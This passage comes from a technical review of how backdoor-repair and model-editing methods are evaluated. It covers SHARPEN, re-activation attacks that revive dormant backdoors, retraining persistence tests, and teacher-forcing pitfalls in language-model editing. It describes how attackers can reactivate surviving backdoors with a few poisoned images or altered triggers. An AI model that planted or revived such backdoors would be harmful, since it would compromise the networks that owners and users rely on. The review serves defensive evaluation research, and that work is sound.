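Conclusions about a repair method can also depend on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with an accuracy of about 63%, but left ASR at about 51% on ViT-B/16, so researchers who tested only DenseNets would have recommended it.

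To measure how much a defence's results depend on the dataset, the study introduces the mean absolute difference score. For each experiment,

Difference = (1/n) · Σ |ASR_i − average ASR|

where n is the number of datasets and ASR_i is the result on dataset i. The score is the average of this difference over all experiments. For instance, ASRs of 10%, 20% and 30% on three datasets give (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or 6.7 points. Lower is supposed to be better, but the score ignores accuracy. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came closest to zero, although I-BAU destroyed its ImageNet-1K networks and PDB produced none.

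### Networks with no defect, and running time

An owner often won't know whether a network has a backdoor, so it matters how much a repair method harms a healthy one. On CIFAR-100 networks without a backdoor, NAD reduced average accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. If 2 of every 100 downloaded networks had a backdoor, running NAD on all of them would lower the accuracy of the other 98 by an average of nearly 12 points. A method that works well on clean data can still fail when the data are poisoned. ABL, which trains a new network on the suspect data, reached a normal accuracy of 69.7% on ImageNet-1K when the data were clean, but 0.2% when only 0.5% of the images carried a trigger.

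Most of the table's missing results are from runs that needed too much time or memory. AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours, and some other runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Such failures can distort a comparison, because a method that finishes only the easier runs is averaged over those runs alone. An evaluator should either compare methods on the runs that all of them completed or count an unfinished run as a failure.

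Running times are comparable only when measured on the same hardware, and they should include everything the network's owner has to do, including tuning and preparing any extra models. Abad and colleagues also recommend timing each method on networks without a backdoor, since some methods took longer on them.

### A worked case: SHARPEN

SHARPEN, published in April 2026 by Sun, Chen and colleagues, repairs backdoors, weakness to adversarial examples and unfairness. To remove a backdoor, it first uses a technique called Deep SHAP to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output for a triggered image, in both the defective network and a clean twin. It then selects the layers where the contributions differ most between the two networks and, within those layers, the neurons that differ most.

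The second step searches for better weights for those neurons. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws many random changes, scores each, and draws the next batch from the region around the best ones. It tries to minimise

D(δ) = w₁ · V(δ)/V(0) + w₂ · (accuracy lost) + w₃ · M(δ)/M(0) + w₄ · ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change to the weights and V is the violation, such as the ASR. M measures how far the neurons' outputs on triggered images are from the original network's outputs on clean ones, and the last term discourages large changes. The four weights w₁ to w₄ are settings that the user chooses.

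Each method's score is the relative change in accuracy minus the relative change in the violation, in per cent. The table compares SHARPEN's average score with the next best method's for each kind of test.

| Test | SHARPEN | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 on CIFAR-10 | 97.77 | 93.15 (APRNN) |
| Backdoors, ResNet18 on GTSRB | 104.60 | 94.04 (INNER) |
| Backdoors, VGG16 on ImageNet10 | 86.61 | 83.13 (APRNN) |
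| Adversarial examples, two networks | 96.89 | 91.11 (CARE) |
| Unfairness, two networks | 76.21 | 64.39 (IDNN) |

ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-size photographs. The backdoor tests used BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Each dataset was paired with only one architecture, so when a method does worse on one pairing than another, we can't tell whether the dataset or the architecture caused the difference. CARE, for example, scored over 90 on the first two networks and −1.36 on VGG16.

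SHARPEN leads on every average, but other methods beat it on some tests. SAU beat it on two of the three VGG16 backdoors, by 91.60 to 88.54 and by 102.90 to 86.96, but fell behind on average because it largely failed against Blended. On the VGG13 network, APRNN did slightly better than SHARPEN against Blended, and CARE did slightly better against WaNet. The SHARPEN paper reports one value for each test, without the number of runs or a measure of spread, so a lead of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence that one method is better.

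Two entries for the ResNet18 network cannot be right. INNER's reported accuracy gain of 19.86%, discussed earlier, would take accuracy above 100% whether the change is relative or in percentage points. AI-Lancet reportedly raised the ASR of the WaNet backdoor by 16.31% from 92.82%, which would give 108.0% (relative) or 109.1% (percentage points). A missing minus sign, a wrong starting value or a copying error could explain either entry, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

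The first of these entries affects the paper's headline result. SHARPEN's claimed lead of 10.56 points over INNER is 104.60 minus 94.04, and INNER's average of 94.04 includes the impossible figure. If the sign is wrong, INNER's average falls to about 80.8, CARE takes second place with 90.09, and SHARPEN's lead grows to 14.5 points. If AI-Lancet's sign is also wrong, its average rises from 29.0 to about 39.9, and it stays last. SHARPEN stays first under this correction, but the size of its lead and the identity of its closest rival on this network are unreliable.

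SHARPEN's score of 106.9 on the BadNets version of ResNet18 exceeds 100 because it includes an accuracy gain of 7.02%, which takes the network from 86.89% to about 93.0%. But Sun, Chen and colleagues also list a ResNet18 for the same traffic signs with 98.98% accuracy, which they used for the adversarial tests. If that is the same network before they planted the backdoor, the backdoor lowered its accuracy by about 12 points, and SHARPEN recovered about half of that loss.

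This also allows a rough test of the simplest alternative, using the clean twin. Each backdoored network was trained on clean images for 100 rounds and then on poisoned images for 10 more, so the twin is the same network before the last 10 rounds. Going back to it would remove almost all of the ASR and raise accuracy by 13.9%, for a score of nearly 114. SHARPEN could be useful to someone who has a clean twin but cannot use it, though that situation seems unlikely. SAU, unlike SHARPEN, needs no twin, so comparing their scores doesn't show which would serve an ordinary owner better.

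The running times raise a similar problem. SHARPEN took 80 seconds on average, compared with 486 for INNER and 13,655 for CARE. SHARPEN spent only 4 to 12 seconds finding the neurons, a figure that clearly excludes training the clean twin. CARE's average comes almost entirely from the VGG16 network, where it ran for about 11 hours and achieved nothing. It took less than 10 minutes on each of the other two networks. A method called IR was faster than SHARPEN on VGG13, taking 12 seconds rather than 31, but it lost much more accuracy.

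The paper includes one good simple baseline, in which SHARPEN adjusts randomly chosen neurons. On VGG13, this reduced the BadNets ASR by 0.51%, compared with 99.12% for the neurons SHARPEN selected, which is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters for this backdoor. The choice matters less for unfairness, where adjusting random neurons reduced racial disparity by 36.36%, compared with 90.80% for the selected neurons.

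Replacing the search algorithm, CMA-ES, with RACOS raised the average reduction in unfairness from 78.05% to 87.40% and the average loss of accuracy from 1.84% to 3.02%. Sun, Chen and colleagues prefer CMA-ES because it preserves more accuracy, but RACOS scores higher on their own measure, 84.4 to 76.2. A researcher who uses one standard to compare methods within a paper and another to compare methods across papers can justify almost any choice.

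The experiments show that SHARPEN can remove known backdoors from these networks, usually with little loss of accuracy, when it has triggered images and a clean twin. They don't show that it would work for an owner who has neither.

### Why simple baselines matter

The clearest warning about missing baselines comes from a neighbouring field, which studies tools that correct the code used to define and train a network. Typical faults in this code are an unsuitable learning rate or the wrong activation function (the non-linear function that each neuron applies). The tools mostly retrain the network, so they are not repair methods in the narrow sense, but researchers compare them in the same way.

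*Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) tested three repair methods against random search, which tries settings at random and keeps the best. AutoTrainer watches training for known symptoms, such as neurons that stop responding, and applies a prepared remedy. HEBO and BOHB use the results of earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. The benchmark had 21 artificial faults and nine real ones from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

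They gave each tool 10, 20 or 50 times as long as it took to train the faulty network, and ran it ten times. They also divided the test set, using one part to guide the search and the other to score the result. A fix counted if it improved performance by a statistically significant amount. To measure its size, they computed

Improvement rate = (M_patch − M_fault) / (M_fix − M_fault)

where M is the network's accuracy (or its error, with the sign reversed) after the tool's patch, with the fault, and after the known correct fix. A rate of 1 means that the tool did as well as the known fix. The table gives the number of successes among the 52 cases that all four methods could attempt, and the median improvement rate at the middle time limit.

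| Method | Significant fixes | Median improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| HEBO | 36 of 52 | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 35 of 52 | 0.45 |
| Random search | 33 of 52 | 0.55 |
| AutoTrainer | 27 of 52 | 0.18 |

Random search did clearly better than AutoTrainer and about as well as HEBO and BOHB, both of which had beaten it in their developers' reported tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their networks had 15 adjustable settings on average, compared with six in the earlier tests. Without random search in the table, a reader would credit HEBO's 36 fixes to its method, although random search, given time to try different settings, produced almost as many.

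The time limit also affected the results. Random search found significant fixes for 14 faults at the shortest limit, 17 at the middle one and 23 at the longest. HEBO did slightly better than random search at the longest limit. AutoTrainer gained little from extra time because it has only a few remedies to try, but it could still be the best choice for a fault it recognised. It raised one digit classifier's accuracy from 11% to 99%, while random search averaged 43%.

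In a follow-up study, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT models, giving them the faulty program and asking for better settings. They report that GPT-4 did 82% better at repair than the next best tool, while random search again often beat AutoTrainer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones may well do even better. The real faults came from public forum posts, which GPT-4 may have seen in training along with the answers. But it found the artificial faults more reliably than the real ones, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its whole lead.

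In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues also changed how they judged whether a tool had found the right fault. A network with an unsuitable learning rate might recover as well with a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) as with a better learning rate. If the benchmark accepts only the learning rate, a tool that suggests changing the optimiser counts as wrong. The team therefore searched for other fixes, changing one setting at a time, training each candidate ten times, and accepting those that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per artificial fault and 28 per real one.

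They then measured recall, the share of the true faults that a tool names, against whichever accepted fix best matched the tool's answer. The average recall of a tool called DeepFD rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and GPT-4's rose from 0.84 to 0.91. About 43% of DeepFD's original shortfall from perfect recall therefore came from matching a different accepted fix than the one the benchmark had chosen. The method is lenient, though, because adding accepted fixes can never lower recall, and a tool that makes many suggestions has more chances to match one of them. GPT-4 made 6.5 suggestions per program on average, and its precision, the share of its suggestions that were correct, was 0.46 even with the longer list of fixes.

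The same difficulty arises with methods that repair weights. The experiments with planted neurons showed that a method can miss most of those neurons and still break the backdoor, so an evaluator should not treat one set of neurons as the only right answer.

### Running several tools on one model

Researchers often copy rivals' results from earlier papers because the tools need different software libraries and accept different file formats, which makes them hard to run together. AIREPAIR (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is a platform that makes this easier. It takes a trained network, converts it to the format each tool requires, runs each tool in its own software environment, and measures the network before and after. Users can keep the default settings or supply their own.

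Song and colleagues tested five tools on 11 networks and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three tools on eight of the networks. Apricot adjusts weights directly, DeepRepair retrains the network on extra images made to resemble its failures, and DL2 trains it to obey logical constraints.

| Network | Accuracy before | Apricot | DeepRepair | DL2 |
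|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | −2.65 | +0.50 | −2.16 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | −0.38 | −1.27 | +0.23 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | −1.95 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 46.84% | +9.02 | +10.91 | +0.87 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 | +1.17 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 47.36% | +11.15 | +20.32 | −1.16 |
| Digit classifier, MNIST | 99.45% | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
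| Clothing classifier, Fashion-MNIST | 92.20% | +0.61 | +0.47 | +0.28 |

No tool was best throughout. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine repairs lowered accuracy. DL2 instead aims to increase the share of predictions that satisfy a constraint, and it raised that share by 5 to 10 points on the same three networks. However, its reported gains on the last two networks are impossible because they would push the share above 100%, from 99.96% to 102.51% on MNIST and from 100% to 106.27% on Fashion-MNIST.

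The large gains on CIFAR-100 start from very weak networks. Wu and colleagues' ordinary training gave a comparable network about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while DeepRepair's best result here is 67.68%. The unrepaired networks had evidently not learned the task properly, so further ordinary training might have achieved as much as repair. The comparison doesn't include further training as a baseline.

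Song and colleagues advise owners to try changing weights directly first, then retraining, and finally adding new parts to the network. They argue that direct weight changes need no training data or special hardware. But Apricot, the direct weight-change tool in their table, does need training data, because it compares the network with others trained on parts of that data. DeepRepair, which retrains the network, gained more than Apricot on all three CIFAR-100 networks. An owner with the original data and enough computing power would have done better on those networks by starting with retraining.

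## Testing whether the defect stays removed

A low attack success rate (ASR) right after a repair is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, because the ASR depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Suppose a network gives the target class a probability of 99% on every triggered image, and a repair lowers this to 45% and raises the true class to 50%. The ASR falls from 100% to 0%, but the repaired network still responds to the trigger, since a clean network would give the target class almost no probability on those images. A small change to the image or the weights could make the target class the top prediction again.

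An evaluator should test whether the known trigger still works, whether close variants of it work, and whether the backdoor returns after later changes to the network, such as further fine-tuning. The usual attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the known trigger still works.

### Close variants of the trigger

An evaluator who planted the backdoor can easily produce the simplest variants by moving the trigger, enlarging it or making it fainter. An attacker can also search for a variant that works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested six repair methods against such searches. They planted seven backdoors in PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave each method clean images equal to 5% of the training set. They then searched for a slightly altered version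 of each trigger, once with full knowledge of the repaired network's weights and once using only the scores it returned.

The table shows the average ASR over the seven backdoors. NC reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. FST resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old weights.

| Network | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, scores only |
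|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Repaired with NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| Repaired with FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Repaired with SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.00% | 56.98% |

Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that the backdoors were dormant, not eliminated. The last row makes their CIFAR-10 results much weaker evidence for this than they first appear. NC and NAD often failed to lower the ASR at all. For the other four methods, altered triggers found using only the network's scores had an average ASR of 58.5%, barely above the 57.0% on clean networks. When the weights were known, the averages were 92.2% for these methods and 85.0% on clean networks. Most of the backdoors' apparent return is ordinary weakness to adversarial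 examples, which clean networks share.

The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker knew the weights, altered triggers had an ASR of 71.04% on repaired networks and 39.76% on clean ones. When the attacker had only the scores, the ASR was 40.81% on repaired networks and 14.02% on clean ones. These are averages over all six methods, including any repairs that failed outright, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the backdoors partly survived.

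They also looked for surviving backdoors inside the networks. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how the neurons involved in the backdoor respond to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). For N layers,

BEC = (1/N) · Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

where S is the similarity between two networks' responses in one layer. The coefficient is 1 for the unrepaired network and 0 for the clean one. If the similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.4 for the clean one, a layer scores (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67.

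The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose ASR was close to zero, especially those repaired with FST. This is expected because FST mainly disrupts the final layer, which can leave earlier layers responding to the trigger much as before. A high coefficient shows that the trigger signal is still present, but it doesn't show whether that signal can still affect the network's output.

### Return after further training

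Owners often fine-tune a network on new data after a repair, and this alone can bring a backdoor back. Iwahana and colleagues tested a version of their method that prunes the suspect neurons. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, pruning lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 0.30%. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images then raised it to 98.81%.

Clean fine-tuning can also complete a repair. Averaged over six attacks, it lowered the ASR of the pruned networks from 16.84% to 0.17% on Tiny ImageNet, though it raised the ASR from 34.95% to 58.66% on GTSRB and hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. Evaluators should check that pruned neurons stay switched off during such a test, since training can otherwise restore their weights. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the side effects of backdoor defences, corrected its code to switch pruned channels off again after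 every training step.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested repaired networks more harshly by briefly retraining each one on a small set of images, nearly all clean but a very few carrying the trigger and the attacker's label. A network that never had the backdoor should learn little of the association between trigger and label from so few examples, so a rapid rise in attack success rate suggests that the repaired network had kept part of it.

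The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, LC and SSBA). SSBA uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image. BTI reconstructs the trigger and uses it in fine-tuning. "Exact purification" means fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that carry the real trigger.

| Network | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | Rise (points) |
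|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.88% | 98.32% | 95.44 |
| Repaired with FST | 0.66% | 93.94% | 93.28 |
| Repaired with BTI | 1.55% | 92.09% | 90.54 |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.02% | 87.26% | 84.24 |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.48% | 83.90% | 82.42 |
| Exact purification | 1.34% | 2.22% | 0.88 |
| Never backdoored | 0.72% | 2.73% | 2.01 |

Retraining distinguishes repaired networks from clean ones far more clearly than the search for altered triggers does. The difference also held on harder datasets. The average attack success rate after retraining for networks repaired with FT-SAM, FST and BTI was 59% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and 61% to 87% on Tiny ImageNet, while no clean network exceeded 3%.

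FST had the lowest ASR of the five ordinary methods before retraining but the second highest afterwards, so the usual measurement, taken before retraining, did not reveal this weakness. Models repaired by exact purification resisted retraining as well as models that had never had the backdoor. An owner who knows the trigger can therefore make a lasting repair with a simple method, but most owners do not know the trigger.

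Not every repair failed. For I-BAU's repair of BadNets on a ResNet-50, the attack success rate rose only to 17.94%. For ANP's repair of Blended, it rose from 0.29% to 0.82% at a poisoning rate of 1%, a smaller rise than the clean network's, but reached 54.93% at a poisoning rate of 5%. *TARE* likewise concludes that whether a defence removes a backdoor depends on the test condition as well as the method.

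Min and colleagues explain the returns by how far each repair had moved the network. They mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. As t decreased from 1, the attack success rate (ASR) of the ordinary repairs typically rose above 20% when the two sets of weights had about equal shares. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. An evaluator who has both networks and the trigger can run this check without further training.

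### A measure of persistence

A simple measure of persistence is the rise in ASR over a fixed amount of later training:

Rise = ASR after later training − ASR just after the repair

The evaluator should put a never-backdoored network through the same training and subtract its rise:

Excess rise = rise of the repaired network − rise of the never-backdoored network

Here is an example with two repairs of the same backdoor:

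| Network | ASR before later training | ASR after later training | Rise (points) | Excess rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 2% | 42% | 40 | 32 |
| Repair B | 6% | 15% | 9 | 1 |
| Never backdoored | 1% | 9% | 8 | – |

Repair A looks better immediately after the repair, but repair B's effect lasts. The last row shows that a network that never had a backdoor would have risen almost as much as B's 9 points. Without that comparison, an evaluator might also attribute B's rise to a surviving backdoor.

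Evaluations that report how much the attack success rate (ASR) later rises also have to report the ASR immediately after the repair. A repair that leaves the ASR at 100% would otherwise seem perfectly persistent, because the ASR cannot rise any further.

Ideally the never-backdoored network also goes through the repair, because a repair might make any network learn a trigger faster. Min and colleagues apparently retrained their clean networks without repairing them first. Exact purification partly fills this gap by showing that a repaired network can also resist the retraining.

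The amount of later training matters as much as the control. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images very small because a few more would have sharply raised even a clean network's ASR. The clean network's low ASR is therefore partly a result of the design, but the comparison is still fair because every network received the same images. With too many triggered images, all the networks would learn the backdoor and the test would show no difference between them.

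Retraining a repaired network with several amounts of poisoned data keeps the result from depending on one choice of amount. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Networks repaired by fine-pruning or CLP regained a high attack success rate (ASR) after retraining with only 50 poisoned samples, while the ASR rose considerably more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The comparison includes an unrepaired network but not one that never had the backdoor, so it supports a ranking of the three repairs but can't show whether OrthoPurify left any of the backdoor behind.

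### Repairs designed to last

Min and colleagues also proposed a more durable repair, path-aware minimization (PAM). It reconstructs the trigger as BTI does, but computes each adjustment at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, which pushes the repaired network further from the backdoored one. In the CIFAR-10 test above, PAM's average ASR rose only from 2.24% to 4.55%.

The PAM paper reports that the average attack success rate (ASR) after retraining stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, and that PAM reduced clean accuracy by only about 2 points. But its results for Tiny ImageNet are worse, with an average ASR of 7.48% after retraining and a loss of nearly 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the size of the backward step was also chosen separately for different attacks, which an owner could not do without knowing the attack. With the smallest step tried, the ASR of the Blended backdoor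 returned to 33.29%, compared with 0.30% for the largest. The paper suggests taking the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a chosen limit, which an owner could do without knowing the attack.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retraining test on networks repaired with ANP, SAU and BTI. The attack success rate (ASR) rose above 80% in most cases, but again stayed low in clean networks. Zhu and colleagues also argue that PAM inherits BTI's difficulty reconstructing certain triggers, and so works less well when the backdoor relies on features that the network also uses for its ordinary task.

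Their own method, BI-BAU, repairs a network by making it forget the backdoor. A network learning a new task tends to forget old tasks that resemble it. They therefore look for training examples that closely resemble the backdoor's effect but leave the original content of the image intact, so that the network forgets the backdoor and little else. They report that the ASR stays low after retraining, including for the difficult kind of backdoor.

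Persistence tests are still not routine. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* cites both 2024 studies as evidence that a low attack success rate (ASR) does not show that a backdoor has been robustly removed, yet it selects its repaired networks by their ASR on the original trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors from language models, leaves the effect of later fine-tuning to future work.

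### What access the attacker needs

The danger from a backdoor that returns only after retraining depends on what the owner does with the repaired network. Min and colleagues concede that changing the network's weights is unrealistic for most attackers. The backdoor therefore poses little danger if the owner keeps the weights private and never trains the network again. The danger is greater if the owner continues training, even on clean data, as the GTSRB result shows. The attacker's lack of access offers no reassurance if the owner keeps collecting images from the source that supplied the poisoned ones, or publishes the weights for others to fine-tune.

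An attacker who can poison later training could plant a new backdoor instead, but reactivating one that survived repair takes far fewer triggered images. Training on a few such images raised the average ASR to between 84% and 98% in networks repaired by ordinary methods, while the same images left a clean network below 3%.

Some attacks can revive a backdoor without changing the repaired network's weights. Min and colleagues also did this by altering triggered images, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 by an average of 66.13 points. The alterations had little effect on clean networks, partly because they were designed that way after an earlier version fooled clean networks too. Min and colleagues say the attack needs only queries to the repaired network, but they prepared it using a retrained copy of that network, which an outsider would not normally have. When they prepared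 the alterations against one repair method and used them on networks repaired with other methods, the average ASR was 32.1%.

An attacker without access to the repaired network can approximate it if they know the repair method. Whoever planted the backdoor may still have the original network and can run the published repair on it. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested a weaker attack, in which the attacker develops triggers on networks repaired by other methods. Triggers developed against NC, NAD and I-BAU had an average ASR of 80.55% on networks repaired with SAU and 70.33% on those repaired with FST. The published figures for FT-SAM are probably a copying error, because they match those for I-BAU in the test with known weights for every attack. The comparison with clean networks does not cover this test, so some of the success may again be due to ordinary fragility.

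Keeping the repair method secret gives little protection when an adversary has only a few dozen published methods to try. In a realistic test for a privately held network, the adversary would have the original backdoored network and the repair code, but not the owner's clean images, random seed or repaired weights. The adversary could then repair copies of the backdoored network, practise attacking them, and make a limited number of queries to the owner's repaired network. As a control, the same attack would be run on a network that never had a backdoor.

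## Evaluating repairs to language models

A language model answers a question by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adding each to the text so far. There is no fixed list of classes, so an evaluator can't just compare the top class with a label. "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are the same answer, and a reply can begin with the right name and then add something false. Ordinary performance is also harder to measure, because the owner expects one model to do arithmetic, follow instructions and write code, and a repair may damage any of these abilities while leaving the others intact.

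Most of the research concerns either correcting a fact, known as model editing, or removing a backdoor.

### One edited fact

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example from their benchmark, QAEdit. A model gets the husband of Grete Stern wrong, and the edit should make it answer "Horacio Coppola". Three prompts test the result:

| Measure | Prompt | Answer that counts as correct |
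|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalization | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | The model's answer before the edit |

Over many edits, with M the model before editing and M′ the model after it,

Efficacy = share of edited prompts to which M′ gives the new answer

Generalization = share of paraphrased prompts to which M′ gives the new answer

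Locality = share of unrelated prompts to which M′ and M give the same answer

Many papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity". Generalization here is the score after the edit, rather than the gain in score used for classifiers. Some papers add portability, which tests whether the model can reason with the new fact, for example by naming the country where Grete Stern's husband was born.

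A question about an unrelated subject, such as a clock tower, is an easy test of locality. After an edit about Grete Stern's husband, a model that names Horacio Coppola as everyone's husband would still pass it. An evaluator should therefore also ask about other people's marriages and other facts about Stern. Yang, Pan and colleagues point out in *FiNE* that many edits depend too heavily on the subject's name and ignore what the prompt asks about that subject.

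Another weakness of locality scores is that many benchmarks compare the edited model's answer with the one in the dataset ("1859" for the clock tower), not with the model's answer before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, an older benchmark. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched the dataset's answer on only about 33% of them. On the rest, the benchmark was testing whether editing had preserved knowledge that the model never had.

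They propose comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) · log[ p(v) / p′(v) ]

where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities of next token v before and after. Suppose a model gave the right first token of the clock tower's date 90% before an edit and 60% after it, with one alternative taking the rest. The answer is the same, so ordinary locality is perfect, but D rises from 0 to 0.23.

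### Scoring with the correct words supplied

Benchmarks usually score an edit by teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, even if the model would have written different ones, and the score is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

An evaluation that supplies the correct earlier tokens can give a failed edit a high score. Liu, Xu and colleagues discuss an edit that changes a man's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model that ignores the edit wrongly predicts "Illinois" as the first word. The evaluator then supplies "Massachusetts", and almost any model will continue with "Institute of Technology". If each word counts as one token, the failed edit gets three of the four tokens right and scores 75%.

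Yang, Sun and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with a more realistic test. They used six editing methods:

- FT-M fine-tunes part of the model on the new answer.
- MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict the weight changes.
- ROME finds the layer where the model recalls the fact and rewrites the association there.
- MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once.
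- GRACE and WISE store the edits in an added memory.

QAEdit contains 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. For each of three models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B), the researchers tried to correct each wrong answer with a separate edit to the original model. Average efficacy was 95.6% with the usual scoring and 38.9% in the realistic test. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the average for Llama-2 alone. The realistic test also lowered efficacy on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions explain little of the drop.

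The realistic test differs from the usual one in four respects, and the researchers changed them separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Their results fit together into a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add a task instruction to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
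| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Stop cutting the answer at the correct length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For four of the five methods, no longer cutting answers short lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did, although later papers mostly blame teacher forcing. The difference was larger without the task instruction. In that setting, FT-M still scored 100% when the model generated its own tokens, but fell to 20.2% when its answers were no longer cut short.

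Some of the extra text makes the answer wrong. One edited model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another correctly named the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. A better stopping rule could fix the repetition, so an evaluator should count it separately from false answers.

Papers from 2026 still differ in whether they test with teacher forcing. *KLOD* (2026) uses it. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model write freely but stops it at the length of the correct answer, which a real user could not do. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports scores with and without teacher forcing for two methods. AlphaEdit, a popular method, restricts its weight changes to directions that should not affect other stored facts. GLIME, the paper's own method, trains on new facts, replayed earlier edits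 and general examples of good and bad replies. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing teacher forcing lowered AlphaEdit's score from 98.6% to 20.1% and GLIME's from 95.8% to 77.2%. On ZsRE, the same model reached only 41.7% with GLIME, so free writing remains difficult for the newer method too.

### Writing the new answer and choosing it

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same 1,000 edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four ways. The last was a multiple-choice question that offered the model's old answer, the new one and, in some versions, "uncertain".

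| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact answer, written freely | Free answer, judged by a language model | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

The unedited model in the first row scored 45.7% under teacher forcing, so the baseline is effectively 45.7% rather than zero.

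After editing with RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer in 72.5% of cases but chose it in only 41.9% when given multiple-choice questions, not far above the unedited model. Gu, Huang and colleagues conclude that such edits teach the model to produce the right words without replacing what it had learned before. Editing may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since RLEdit and UltraEdit also made it choose "uncertain" much more often. Testing the model with multiple-choice questions about unedited facts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

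One experiment tested whether an edit can be reversed. It inserted 1,000 correct facts, overwrote them with false ones, and then put the correct ones back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round of edits but only 56.8% after the third. An owner who expects to correct the same fact repeatedly should therefore test repeated edits.

### Many edits in sequence

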